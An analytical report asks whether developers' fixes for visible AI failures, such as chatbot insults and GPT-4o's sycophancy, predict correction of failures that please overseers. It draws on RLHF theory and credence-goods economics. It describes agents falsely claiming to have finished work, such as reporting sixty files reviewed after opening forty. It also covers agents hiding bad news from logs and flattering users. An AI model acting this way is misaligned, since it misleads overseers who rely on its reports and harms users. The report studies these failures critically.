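# Whether market correction of today's AI failures predicts correction of superhuman systems that please their overseers

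## Two kinds of AI failure and who notices them

Companies that sell AI systems often repair faults after launch. When customers complain and journalists report it, the developer retrains the model, filters its output or withdraws the feature. Market correction is the removal of a fault because it hurts the developer's sales or reputation or makes the system less useful. Writers on AI safety disagree about which faults it can remove, because some faults do not displease the customer. A system may overstate how much work it has done, how far a research project has advanced or how well a model performed in a safety test. Whoever reads the result has reason to be satisfied until somebody checks it. Checking gets harder as systems come to outperform the people who judge them, and it is unclear whether past repairs predict what will happen then.

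At the start of January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, the AI assistant of the Chinese technology company Tencent, for help with website code and received offensive replies. By his own account, his prompts contained nothing offensive. EyeShenzhen (2026) translated one reply as a complaint that he wasted other people's time every day, ending "Get lost now!" The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that he posted screenshots and a screen recording. Tencent apologised in the comments under his post.

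Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a model that runs commands and edits files on its own) to review sixty files for security faults before a release. The agent opens only forty. It reports the faults in those forty but says it has reviewed all sixty, so the manager approves the release. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) documented real agents claiming complete reviews of files they had never opened, on tasks they could have finished.

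The insult is an embarrassing failure, one that users or the public recognise as a failure when they see it. The false report is an overseer-pleasing failure because it leaves the overseer more satisfied than an honest output would, at least until someone discovers it is false. The overseer is whoever judges a system's output and so shapes its training or sales, such as a paid rater, a customer, a manager or a safety team.

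### How training rewards what the overseer believes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways developers shape how a model behaves. Raters compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give each output a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a large gap means near certainty. The developer then adjusts the original model towards outputs with a high r, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The quality of an output affects this process only through the raters' choices, and raters can base those choices only on what they see and understand.

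*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works out what follows when raters see only part of what a system did. The rater's estimate of an output can be split up as

estimated value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

and training that raises the left side may do so through any term on the right. In the paper's examples an agent completes tasks in a user's terminal while the evaluator reads a log of the commands' output. An agent that keeps bad news out of the log can earn a higher rating than its work deserves, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The opposite distortion, overjustification, occurs when the agent accepts a worse course of action so that the evaluator will not underrate it, for instance by logging more than the task needs. The evaluator's suspicion matters here. Past a certain threshold of expected concealment, hiding no longer pays. The examples are deliberately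 simple, so they establish that the incentive can exist and leave open how often it bites in a commercial model.

A rater who reads the insult correctly believes the response is bad and marks it down, so r falls. In the file review, a rater who does not open the agent's record can't tell that "all sixty reviewed" is false. That rater will probably prefer it to an honest "forty reviewed, twenty to go", and the reward model learns that preference.

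Developers also train agents against automated graders, which can be test programs or other models, and the same gap can reappear there. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that a grader which credits a claimed accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated outputs, which raised its scores from the judging model without improving its accuracy. Much depends on the grader, though. In another test they cite, a fixed, persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

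### The five steps of market correction

Training is only half of the matter, since a developer can change the training once a fault starts to hurt. For that to happen, five things have to go right in order:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone traces it to the model, and not to the user, the data or a colleague.
3. It costs a person or firm that can take its money elsewhere.
4. The developer can measure it, and so can tell whether a new version does it less.
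5. The fix changes the behaviour instead of its appearance.

The Yuanbao insult got through the early steps within days. The user noticed it as soon as he read the reply. Tencent checked its log and, according to EyeShenzhen, confirmed that he had done nothing to provoke it. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) adds that the company ruled out human intervention, attributed the insult to a rare error in generating text, and promised to investigate and to improve the model. The harm to Tencent is less clear, because the press accounts give no count of users who left. The best evidence that the company expected some loss is how quickly it apologized. Such abuse is easy to measure, because a developer can run thousands of coding conversations through a new version and search the replies for it.

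The January repair, whatever it involved, was incomplete. In February a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year's Eve image and, after several rounds of changes, received an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports a second apology and promise of correction. But when a repair of this kind is incomplete, the next user who is insulted starts the process of complaint and correction again.

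An older case shows that a company may correct a failure even when the person harmed is not the one paying. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer, the musician Ashley Beauchamp, and wrote a poem about its own uselessness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, Fortune). People waiting for a parcel have often not chosen the carrier, and one annoyed recipient poses little commercial threat. The pressure on DPD came from publicity, as Beauchamp's post drew nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbot goes rogue during customer service exchange*. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reports that DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI element at once.

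The file review may stop at the first step. The manager has a finished-looking report and no reason to open the agent's record. Suppose that, months later, an attacker exploits a flaw in one of the twenty unread files. Somebody now notices a failure, but which one? An engineer may have changed the file since the review, or the flaw may be one that a careful reviewer would also have missed. The agent's record would settle it, if the company kept it and thinks to look. The loss falls on a paying customer, which is favourable to correction, but it falls late, after the customer has renewed the contract on the strength of good reports. (Economists have worked out formal conditions under which honesty pays a seller whose buyers cannot inspect the goods, and delay of this kind bears on them.)

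Developers can measure some of these failures more easily than others. Smyth and colleagues could establish which files an agent had opened from its tool calls alone, so a developer has an easy and fairly objective test for this particular overstatement. Where no such trace exists, the developer may fall back on a model as judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that such judges take confident closing language as evidence that an agent completed the task, even though false reports contain the same language.

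The two cases differ most at the fifth step. A developer who receives complaints about false reports can train the model to finish its reviews or to disclose what it left unfinished. Training can also unintentionally produce reports whose gaps are harder for customers to spot. Either change reduces complaints. Training can hardly hide insults in the same way, because an insult that nobody recognises is mostly no longer an insult.

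Market correction doesn't require users to catch every instance, because a developer corrects a class of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers delegate a million tasks a month, the AI falsely reports completing 10,000 of them, and customers catch one in twenty of these false reports. The detection share, meaning the fraction of failures noticed by someone able to put pressure on the developer, is then 5%. That still leaves 500 causes for complaint, which is plenty to justify a repair. The repair's effect on failures like the other 9,500 depends on transfer, which is how far a fix trained on noticed failures also removes unnoticed ones. The fix should reach both groups if they resemble each other, but if customers catch mainly the clumsy reports, it may remove those and leave the convincing ones in place.

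### How a pleasing report becomes embarrassing

Embarrassing and overseer-pleasing failures are two ends of a scale, and a single output can move from one end toward the other. Yang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to repair a database that lacked some of its tables. The agent added code and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined its code and found that it discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent's report pleased the developer, a paying user, only until the restart showed it was false, and then it was as embarrassing as a rude reply.

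A failure's place on the scale depends mostly on how much effort it takes to detect. Sometimes one question is enough. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mainly on his own work with two of Anthropic's models, Ryan Greenblatt writes that an agent that had claimed to be finished would typically admit it wasn't as soon as he asked whether it had carried out the full instructions. In the file review, someone has to compare the report with the record. Failures are hardest to detect in tasks where experts disagree and no program can grade the answer, and a customer may never learn that the work was poor. Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, a general drive to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of actual success. He suspects that it comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, and he does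 not think the models he used were pursuing a deliberate plan to deceive.

Failures also become easier to notice over time, which supports the optimist. Customers who have been misled once check more, competitors publish comparisons, and researchers build detectors such as the one Yang and colleagues offer. The pessimist replies that more capable systems take on longer and harder work, which takes more effort to check.

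### Three reports and their readers

Three kinds of overstated report matter most for the argument, and they go to different people.

An AI reports that a task is complete to the customer or manager who delegated it. That person usually has to use the result, so they have some chance of noticing defects, and they can often switch suppliers.

Research progress is different. The report goes to whoever directs the research, which may be a client but is increasingly a team inside an AI company that uses its own models. Greenblatt describes seemingly making good progress and later discovering that much less had happened. A company that wastes months this way has good reason to object, but it may not find out, because disappointing research results have many innocent explanations.

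Safety results go first to the developer's safety team and its executives, who decide whether to release a model. Outsiders later read them in the system card, the report on a model's capabilities, tests and safety that the developer publishes with it. A favourable result pleases nearly everyone who receives it because it lets the launch go ahead. If that result is wrong, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

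### The inference and two early objections

Developers have removed AI failures that embarrassed them. This report examines whether that implies they will also remove failures that please a system's overseers, even once the system outperforms the people judging it.

Two comments on internet forums stated the main objection before the 2026 studies of agents' reports appeared. One replied to a forecast that AI agents would be obedient. The forecaster argued that disobedience makes a product less valuable, so market pressure will either fix it or visibly fail to. The commenter replied that disobedience lowers a product's value only if someone detects it and it soon costs the user money, and that otherwise the market may reward it. The commenter imagined an agent that works out how a fraud-detection system operates and uses that knowledge to commit fraud on its user's behalf, while the user sees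 only payments going through smoothly. This example is a little weaker than it seems, because banks lose money to fraud and look for it even when the user is content. A false report to a manager probably illustrates the point better, since no injured third party is looking for it.

The other comment was posted under Leopold Aschenbrenner's March 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?*, which argued that a company won't be able to deploy its most powerful systems if it can't show that they are safe. The commenter, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Akash, agreed that safety has commercial value but worried that commerce pushes companies towards systems that appear to do what users want. Akash expected developers to spend heavily on preventing public fiascos, and doubted that methods good at suppressing visible misbehaviour would keep working in more powerful systems. Akash thought companies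 that solved only the problems that blocked sales would probably fool themselves about the rest.

Another participant defended Aschenbrenner by arguing that he was counting on more than customers. Pressure would also come from governments, the press and industry standards, perhaps through tests that are harder to fool than an ordinary user. That is a fair reading of the essay, and it makes his argument depend less on market correction and more on public demand for proof in advance. The problem of detection remains, however. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that people cannot prevent bad behaviour they cannot detect, and that the current kind of human supervision will fail for superhuman systems. His optimism depends on society refusing to accept an ambiguous answer about safety, which assumes that people will recognise the answer as ambiguous.

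## What economic theory says about sellers who please the buyer

Long before companies sold AI, economists studied markets where customers cannot tell what they have bought, starting with car repair and medical care. They asked when a seller who cares only about money will still do the work and report it honestly. Anyone who argues that the market will correct AI failures must answer the same question about AI developers.

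### Goods that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by looking at it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it.

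*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, the buyer can see whether the problem was fixed but can't tell whether the treatment was the right one. For example, a car may run again after a mechanic replaces a gearbox that didn't need replacing. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but can't observe whether he got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins.

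A chatbot's answer can belong to any of these classes, depending on the question. A user who asks for a recipe finds out whether it was good by eating the dish, but one who asks whether a contract clause would hold up in court may never find out whether the answer was right, because most clauses never reach a court.

Code with tests is easier to judge. If the customer writes the tests and runs them before accepting the program, the behaviour they cover is close to a search good. Faults outside the tests may appear once people use the program, and a security hole that no attacker finds may never appear at all. (Dulleck and colleagues list software among their prime examples of credence goods.)

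An alignment result is a finding about whether an AI system pursues the goals its developer intended. Suppose a research team reports that a new training method has made a model honest. The developer wants honesty but cannot observe it directly, which makes it a credence good in the second sense. Even if the model behaves well for a year, the developer doesn't know whether the method was responsible or whether the good behaviour will last, so the first sense applies too.

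Sellers of credence goods can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment is doing more than the problem needs, and overcharging is billing for work the seller never did. In these terms, the agent that opened forty files and reported sixty overcharged for twenty. If any of those twenty contained a fault, the agent also undertreated.

### When a good name is worth more than a lie

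In 1981, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the classic account of why sellers resist such temptations. A seller with a good reputation can charge more than its costs, but only while buyers keep returning, so cheating brings a gain now and puts that extra income at risk. They assume that buyers discover poor quality by using the product. For a credence good, the account must also include the chance that the buyer ever finds out.

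Let g be the seller's gain from overstating in one period and p the premium it earns from the customer per period. Let q be the chance that the customer discovers the overstatement and leaves. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a unit of money due next period is worth today. A customer who leaves takes away δp next period, then δ²p, then δ³p and so on, which adds up to δp/(1−δ). Honesty therefore pays if

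g ≤ q · δp/(1−δ)

With g = 5, p = 10 and δ = 0.9, the customer's future business is worth 90, so q must be at least 5/90, or 5.6%. This threshold is low, and an optimist can reasonably cite it. The imaginary customers who caught one false report in twenty, or 5%, nearly meet it.

The threshold for q rises quickly, however, if the premium falls or the customer discovers the overstatement later. If competitors force the premium down to 5, the future business is worth only 45 and q must reach 11%. If the customer instead discovers the overstatement twelve periods later than in the first example, the seller collects its premium in the meantime, so the loss shrinks from 90 to about 25 and the required q rises to about 20%.

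Frequent use helps the customer catch false reports. Someone who delegates twenty tasks a month and has a 5% chance of catching each false report has a 64% chance of catching at least one if all twenty are false. This assumes the chances are independent. If the customer misses one report because it is convincing, and the same model writes the other nineteen in the same convincing way, the real chance could be much nearer 5%.

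The inequality describes a seller who decides whether to lie. AI developers seldom make that decision, but they do choose how much to spend on removing whatever tendency to overstate training leaves in a model. That choice depends on the same quantities. If each overstatement affects a different customer, preventing one saves the developer q × 90 in expected future business and costs it the 5 it would have gained from pleasing that customer. The net gain is 40 at q = 50% but only 0.4 at q = 6%, so a developer guided by revenue would pay a hundred times less to prevent a failure that may harm the customer just as much. Below q = 5.6%, preventing overstatements loses money even if the engineering is free.

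The least certain number here is g. If customers like an honest "forty reviewed, twenty to go" as much as a false "sixty", then g is zero and any chance of detection makes the repair the better choice. Experiments on users can test whether they do. Developers may also want honest models for reasons unrelated to revenue.

### A laboratory market for treatments

Dulleck and colleagues used a laboratory credence-goods market to test what keeps sellers honest, with 936 students as buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller could tell which. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. Anyone who did not trade received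 1.6 for the round. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played sixteen rounds.

The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, in all sixteen combinations:

- Liability obliged the seller to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability obliged the seller to charge for the treatment actually provided.
- Reputation let buyers recognise a seller they had met before and recall how that seller had treated them.
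- Competition let buyers see all four sellers' prices and choose among them.

On standard assumptions, a market with none of these should collapse. The seller will provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this gets 10 half the time, or 5 on average. He gets 1.6 by staying out, and prices were whole numbers, so he will pay at most 3. At that price the seller makes a profit of 1 and would also rather stay out. Either liability or verifiability should be enough to restore full trade.

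The table gives the outcomes for eight of the sixteen combinations. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers realised. Undertreatment is the share of buyers needing the expensive treatment who received the cheap one.

| Protection for the buyer | Market | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
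| None | Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| None | Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability | Baseline | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Verifiability | Reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |
| Liability | Baseline | 82% | 84% | ruled out |
| Liability | Reputation and competition | 98% | 96% | ruled out |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability on its own had no measurable effect. Sellers who had to bill truthfully mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and then provided it. Without liability or verifiability, reputation and competition brought in more buyers but did not significantly reduce undertreatment. Buyers in the unprotected baseline earned an average of 1.00 a round, less than they would have earned by not trading.

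The failure of reputation in this experiment is limited evidence about other markets. Dulleck and colleagues had predicted that reputation would change little, because buyers in the market with reputation alone could not choose their seller and everyone knew when the game would end. Buyers also knew only their own history with a seller. An AI developer faces published tests and a press that reports failures to everyone, which the experiment didn't try to reproduce.

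The market with both reputation and competition is more troubling for optimists about market correction. In theory, sellers could behave well for most of the game, because buyers could reward a good seller by returning, yet efficiency was 14%. These buyers were also better informed than many AI customers, since anyone who received too little treatment saw a payoff of zero for it at the end of the round.

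Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, who used a market for experience goods. Every buyer in that market needed high quality, so buyers always discovered cheating, and reputation had a large effect. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the possibility of undetected cheating explains the difference, which is the role q plays in the inequality. However, these were separate experiments, and other differences between them may have contributed.

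Two results support optimism about market correction. In the unprotected baseline, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all sixteen rounds, although cheating paid better. Verifiability also became useful once reputation and competition were added, with undertreatment falling from 60% to 36% and efficiency rising from 16% to 46%. An agent's record of the files it opened is a kind of verifiability. On this evidence, a customer who has such records and can also change supplier is much better off than one who has only the records, although more than a third of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment still did not get it.

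Liability is the obvious remedy, but it is hardest to apply where buyers need it most, because a court must establish that the treatment failed. Dulleck and colleagues note that courts often cannot do this even in medicine, where a patient's pain, for example, is hard to prove. A customer could make a supplier pay for code that fails an agreed test, but it is much less clear what event would trigger payment for a wrong alignment result.

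### Telling buyers what they already believe

So far the buyer has been ignorant. Buyers usually have opinions too, and a seller can look competent by agreeing with them.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a firm can give employees an incentive to agree with the boss simply by trying to make them work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model simply. A boss needs to estimate a number X, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can study the problem and produce an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder he works. The boss has her own rougher estimate, B. She wants to reward effort, but if nobody will ever learn more about X, she can judge the employee only by how close his report is to B.

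This makes some sense as a way to pay for effort. Both estimates centre on the truth, so careful work tends to land nearer to B than a lazy guess would. But an employee who has some idea of what the boss thinks can earn more by shading his report toward her view. If his study gives 10 and he believes her figure is 6, he will earn more by reporting 8. The boss then gets a mixture of his findings and her own opinion instead of the independent estimate she wanted. If she could later learn the true value of X, she could pay him according to how close his report was to X, and he would have no reason to shade it.

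A rater in RLHF is in the boss's position whenever she scores an answer she cannot check. In Prendergast's remedy, the firm weakens the incentive, sometimes by dropping performance pay altogether, and accepts less effort in exchange for honesty. Developers do something partly similar when they penalize a model for moving away from its starting point during training. A heavier penalty limits how far the model can move towards the raters' opinions, but also how much it can learn from the raters.

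Aligning the adviser's interests more closely with the buyer's doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who, like the decision-maker, wants the best project chosen, but who ignores what she could gain by rejecting them all. The adviser favours projects that look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them. A research agent could do the same if its training rewarded it for getting proposals accepted.

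*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) applies the same logic to a market. The sellers are news outlets that want a reputation for quality, and the customers are trying to work out which outlets are accurate. A customer who reads something that contradicts her beliefs can conclude either that she was wrong or that the outlet is unreliable. If she is confident in her beliefs, she will think the second is more likely, so a truthful but surprising report can damage an outlet's reputation for accuracy.

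Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a project is on schedule. Her AI supplier's system is equally likely to be excellent, and always right, or ordinary, and right 85% of the time. The supplier knows that its system is ordinary, and the system's analysis indicates that the project is late. Because the manager's initial confidence was well founded, the probability that the project is late is now 59%.

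If the manager assumes that suppliers report what they find, a report of "late" lowers her estimate of the chance that the system is excellent from 50% to 41%, and a report of "on schedule" raises it to 53%. The supplier therefore gains by reporting "on schedule" when "late" is more probable, even though the manager reasons correctly and does not enjoy good news for its own sake.

Now suppose the manager sometimes learns the truth before she renews the contract. A wrong report then proves that the system is ordinary, and a correct one raises her estimate to 54%. If she is certain to learn the truth, the supplier does better by reporting "late", because that report is more likely to be right. In this example, honesty becomes the better policy once her chance of learning the truth reaches about 57%. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude more generally that bias is less severe when customers receive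 independent evidence about what happened.

The two economists also expect more bias in stories whose outcomes stay unknown for some time, according to a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). Errors in weather forecasts and tested code show up quickly. It may take years to learn whether a research programme is on the right track, and a claim that a system would behave safely in an emergency may go untested until the emergency happens.

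Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, because a rival may publish what the first outlet left out. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer assume instead that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, and their result is less encouraging. When readers disagree, outlets divide the market and slant in different directions, so someone who read all of them could piece together an unbiased view. But competition for readers who share a belief only lowers prices, and every outlet slants the same way. Customers who delegate work to an AI are probably like readers who share a belief, because nearly all of them hope to hear that the work is finished.

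### How an honest expert can win a comparison

In the models of Prendergast and of Gentzkow and Shapiro, speakers who want to look competent shift their reports towards what the listener expects. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) show in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that this need not happen when the listener compares two speakers and picks one. Their main application is training chatbots through human comparisons, so their result is the most direct theoretical support for the optimist.

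The truth is a number drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1. There are two speakers, an expert who knows the number exactly and a quack who knows nothing about it. Both speakers know who the expert is, but the judge considers them equally likely to be the expert. The speakers simultaneously send her a number. She also has her own rough signal, which equals the truth plus an error drawn uniformly from −e to e, with e no larger than 1. She then chooses one speaker. She wants to choose the expert, and each speaker wants to be chosen.

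The judge can use her signal only to rule out messages further than e from it, which cannot be true. If the expert tells the truth, his message always passes this check, so a message that fails must be the quack's, and the other message is the answer. If both pass, and the quack chose his number at random with every number in the range equally likely, her evidence favors neither message and she can choose either.

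Whether the quack keeps choosing evenly depends on how the judge settles these ties. If she tosses a coin, the quack wants only to survive the check, and numbers near the middle of the range survive more often because her signal seldom falls near the ends. With e = 0.1, a message in the middle, at 0, survives 10% of the time, while a message at the end, at 1, survives only 5% of the time. So the quack keeps to the middle. The judge, expecting this, would realise that in a tie between a central message and one near the end, the one near the end must come from the expert. Tossing a coin would then no longer be her best choice, so the arrangement would not last.

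Hörner and Onuchic repair it by having the judge favour the more extreme message in a tie, where "extreme" means only that the message was less likely to seem plausible beforehand. In the version they work out in most detail, the more extreme message wins with a probability that rises from one half at the centre to 1 − e/3 at the ends. With e = 0.1 again, a message at the end survives 5% of the time and then wins 96.7% of the time, which gives the quack a 4.8% chance of selection. A message at the centre survives 10% of the time and then wins 48.3% of the time, which also gives 4.8%. The quack therefore gains nothing by pandering and is willing to spread his messages evenly.

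The expert's rival has messages that are spread in the same way, so no message gives the expert a built-in advantage either. A true message always survives the check but a false one might not, so lying can only reduce how often he is selected.

The judge's success rate follows from the chance of a tie. Two points drawn evenly from the range lie a distance d apart with density 1 − d/2. When the quack's message is d away from the truth, it survives with probability 1 − d/(2e), or never if d exceeds 2e. Averaging the second expression over the first gives e − e²/3 as the probability that both messages survive. The judge picks wrongly in half of those cases and in no others, so she finds the expert with probability

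1 − e/2 + e²/6

This matches the value Hörner and Onuchic obtain, which is 95% at e = 0.1, 79% at e = 0.5 and 67% at e = 1, compared with 50% for a judge who chooses blindly. They also prove that no other procedure does better in this setting, including a longer debate between the speakers or a selection rule the judge announces in advance.

This result partly supports both sides of the question about superhuman systems. The expert stays honest however poor the judge's signal is, so the judge need not be as capable as the system she judges. But a weaker judge picks the quack more often, and at e = 1 she does so a third of the time, even though everything else is working as well as it can.

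### What the protection depends on

The argument needs the judge to favour the surprising answer in a tie. She is indifferent in a tie, so she loses nothing by doing this, but she has no motive to do it either. Hörner and Onuchic show that pandering returns if each system's reward depends only on how likely the judge thinks it is to be the informed one, because two systems that look equally credible must then receive equal rewards. They also cite evidence that human preference data favours answers matching the user's beliefs, which is the opposite of the tie-breaking they need. The truthful outcome is also only one of several that the model allows. In another, both messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random.

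In several extensions of the model, the expert stays honest while the quack panders. This happens when the true answers cluster around the middle, or when one speaker starts with a better reputation. If the judge thinks a speaker is 60% likely to be the expert, and e is 0.5, that speaker, when ignorant, will give only answers in the middle two-thirds of the range. For AI, this implies that a leading brand's fabrications should be safer and more agreeable than an unknown rival's, which researchers could test.

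The expert doesn't have to know everything, but the proof requires the quack's information to be a degraded copy of the expert's. It doesn't apply if the two have independent evidence about the truth, as rival systems trained on different data may well have. Hörner and Onuchic leave open what happens with more than two speakers.

Their expert also differs from an agent reporting on its own work. The expert loses nothing by telling the truth, because a true answer doesn't make him look less capable. An agent that truthfully reports finishing forty of sixty files reveals that it has done less than its rival claims. A judge who prefers finished work may choose the rival, and favouring surprising answers in ties won't help if she doesn't consider them tied.

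All of this assumes that exactly one of the two speakers is the expert. Suppose instead that every system on offer has the same fault, for instance because all the developers trained their agents with graders who could not check the work. The judge is then comparing two quacks. She still picks one, and the developer still learns something from her choice, but neither message is connected to the truth, and her choice can't change that. If she favours the more surprising message, she rewards only surprise.

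A well-informed judge might at least notice that something was wrong. If both quacks send the central message, 0, it passes her check only 10% of the time when e = 0.1, so she will usually see that neither can be right. For a poorly informed judge, with e = 1, it passes 75% of the time. So the judge who knows least relative to the task is the most likely to accept a fault that all the systems share.

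Ordinary RLHF may come close to this situation. The two answers a rater compares often come from the same model, which either has the relevant information or lacks it, and both may overstate. Systems from different suppliers can differ more. If even one supplier sold a system whose reports were true, buyers would again have an expert to find, but they would still need to know enough to recognize when its rivals' reports were false.

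## What developers corrected in products already on sale

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Ordinary users recognised the failure even though the behaviour was pleasing, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

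### An update that users liked in testing

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about one answer, usually before they can know how the advice will turn out.

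The update generally looked good in offline tests, which run a model on fixed prompts, and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

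The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. According to OpenAI, some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a warning but chose to trust users' reactions instead.

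OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately began complaining. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back the update, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanations don't establish why a version of ChatGPT that pleased its test users embarrassed the company a few days later. In an A/B test, each person judges only the answers they receive. Flattery may be less convincing once people compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praises everyone extravagantly. The users who complained most loudly may also have had different tastes from the average user.

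Later complaints suggest how users catch sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Users noticed stock praise at the start of answers, and contradictions when they reframed a question. Some compared ChatGPT with rival chatbots. Others tested it on things they already knew. One startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Most of these methods need either a visible pattern or some independent knowledge, so a user with neither would probably miss a wrong answer that agreed with them in a neutral tone.

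The rollback was only a partial repair. It restored a version from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version had been in use for about a month before the more extreme one provoked an outcry. In March, users who experienced a possible fault as a benefit had emailed Altman and other company leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

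The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Their account doesn't establish how many of them used the March version, or how much the chatbot contributed in each case. It does show that a product that pleases its users can do far more serious harm than the foolish praise that drew public ridicule.

OpenAI made a more substantial repair in August with GPT-5, scoring the model's answers for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the standard version scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These improvements are large, but they cover only what the grader could recognise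 as sycophancy. At least one person in the Reddit sample still complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything.

### Customers who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. The next day, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. He also acknowledged that the component choosing which model answered each question had failed for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

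A week after GPT-5 launched, Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) reported that OpenAI was reworking the model's tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that GPT-5 would use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests counted as flattery, because users in Noshin and colleagues' study recognised sycophancy partly by stock praise of this kind.

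In April, the more sycophantic model had scored better on OpenAI's measures of user satisfaction. GPT-5 did better on the company's sycophancy tests in August, but this time customers complained about the correction. The pressure continued into October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

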